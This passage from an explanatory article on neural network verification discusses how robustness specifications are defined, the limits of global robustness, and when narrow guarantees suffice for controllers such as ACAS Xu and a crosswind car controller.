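Researchers have tried to define larger regions. Fijalkow proposed using a generative model, a network that produces new examples, to obtain a very large and representative set of inputs. The guarantee then depends on how well that model represents real inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* instead groups inputs by which neurons they activate. In the example network, all positive inputs activate the first ReLU and not the second, so one pattern covers half the interval. Such a pattern can cover far more than a small ball, but the specification then depends partly on the network being tested. If the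 network activates the same neurons for a pedestrian and a lamp post, a proof that both receive the same label would confirm a misclassification.

Global robustness extends the requirement to all inputs, but no classifier with more than one class can give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs, because its classes have to meet somewhere. One version allows the label to change only where the network has low confidence. This version covers all inputs but still requires only consistency, so a network that confidently gave every image the same wrong label would satisfy it.

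### Where a narrow guarantee is enough

Johnson (2025), in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, asked whether the field's progress had been useful so far. The answer depends heavily on the network's inputs. The objection about coverage is strong against anyone who presents certified test images as proof that an image classifier is safe. It is weaker when a program certifies each input as it arrives, as the Dafny certifier can, because the certified region then surrounds the input being classified. Such a certificate protects against small, deliberate changes to that input, but not against a wrong label.

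The coverage objection hardly applies to controllers with few inputs. The crosswind controller has two, and its property covers every pair of readings that can occur while the model's assumptions hold. The ACAS Xu networks have five, including the distance to another aircraft and its direction. The system's designers wrote requirements in those terms. One is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This requirement covers a range of situations, and an aviation expert can judge whether it is sensible.

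Such a requirement is still partial, because a network that always advised a weak left turn, whatever the other aircraft was doing, would satisfy it. Engineers can add more requirements, and a proof about the whole system can show whether they are sufficient, as it does for the crosswind car. For the collision-avoidance network, such a proof would need a model of how both aircraft move and how pilots respond to the advice.

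These controllers also depend on accurate measurements. The car's proof assumes that its sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. If a camera and a second neural network estimated the position, someone would have to establish that limit for images of every road, season and kind of light, and no formula defines that set of images. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle is not currently easy to apply to vision or language. They regard statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors as a complement to their method. Combining such a guarantee with the controller's proof would give a result that holds with a certain probability instead of on every journey.
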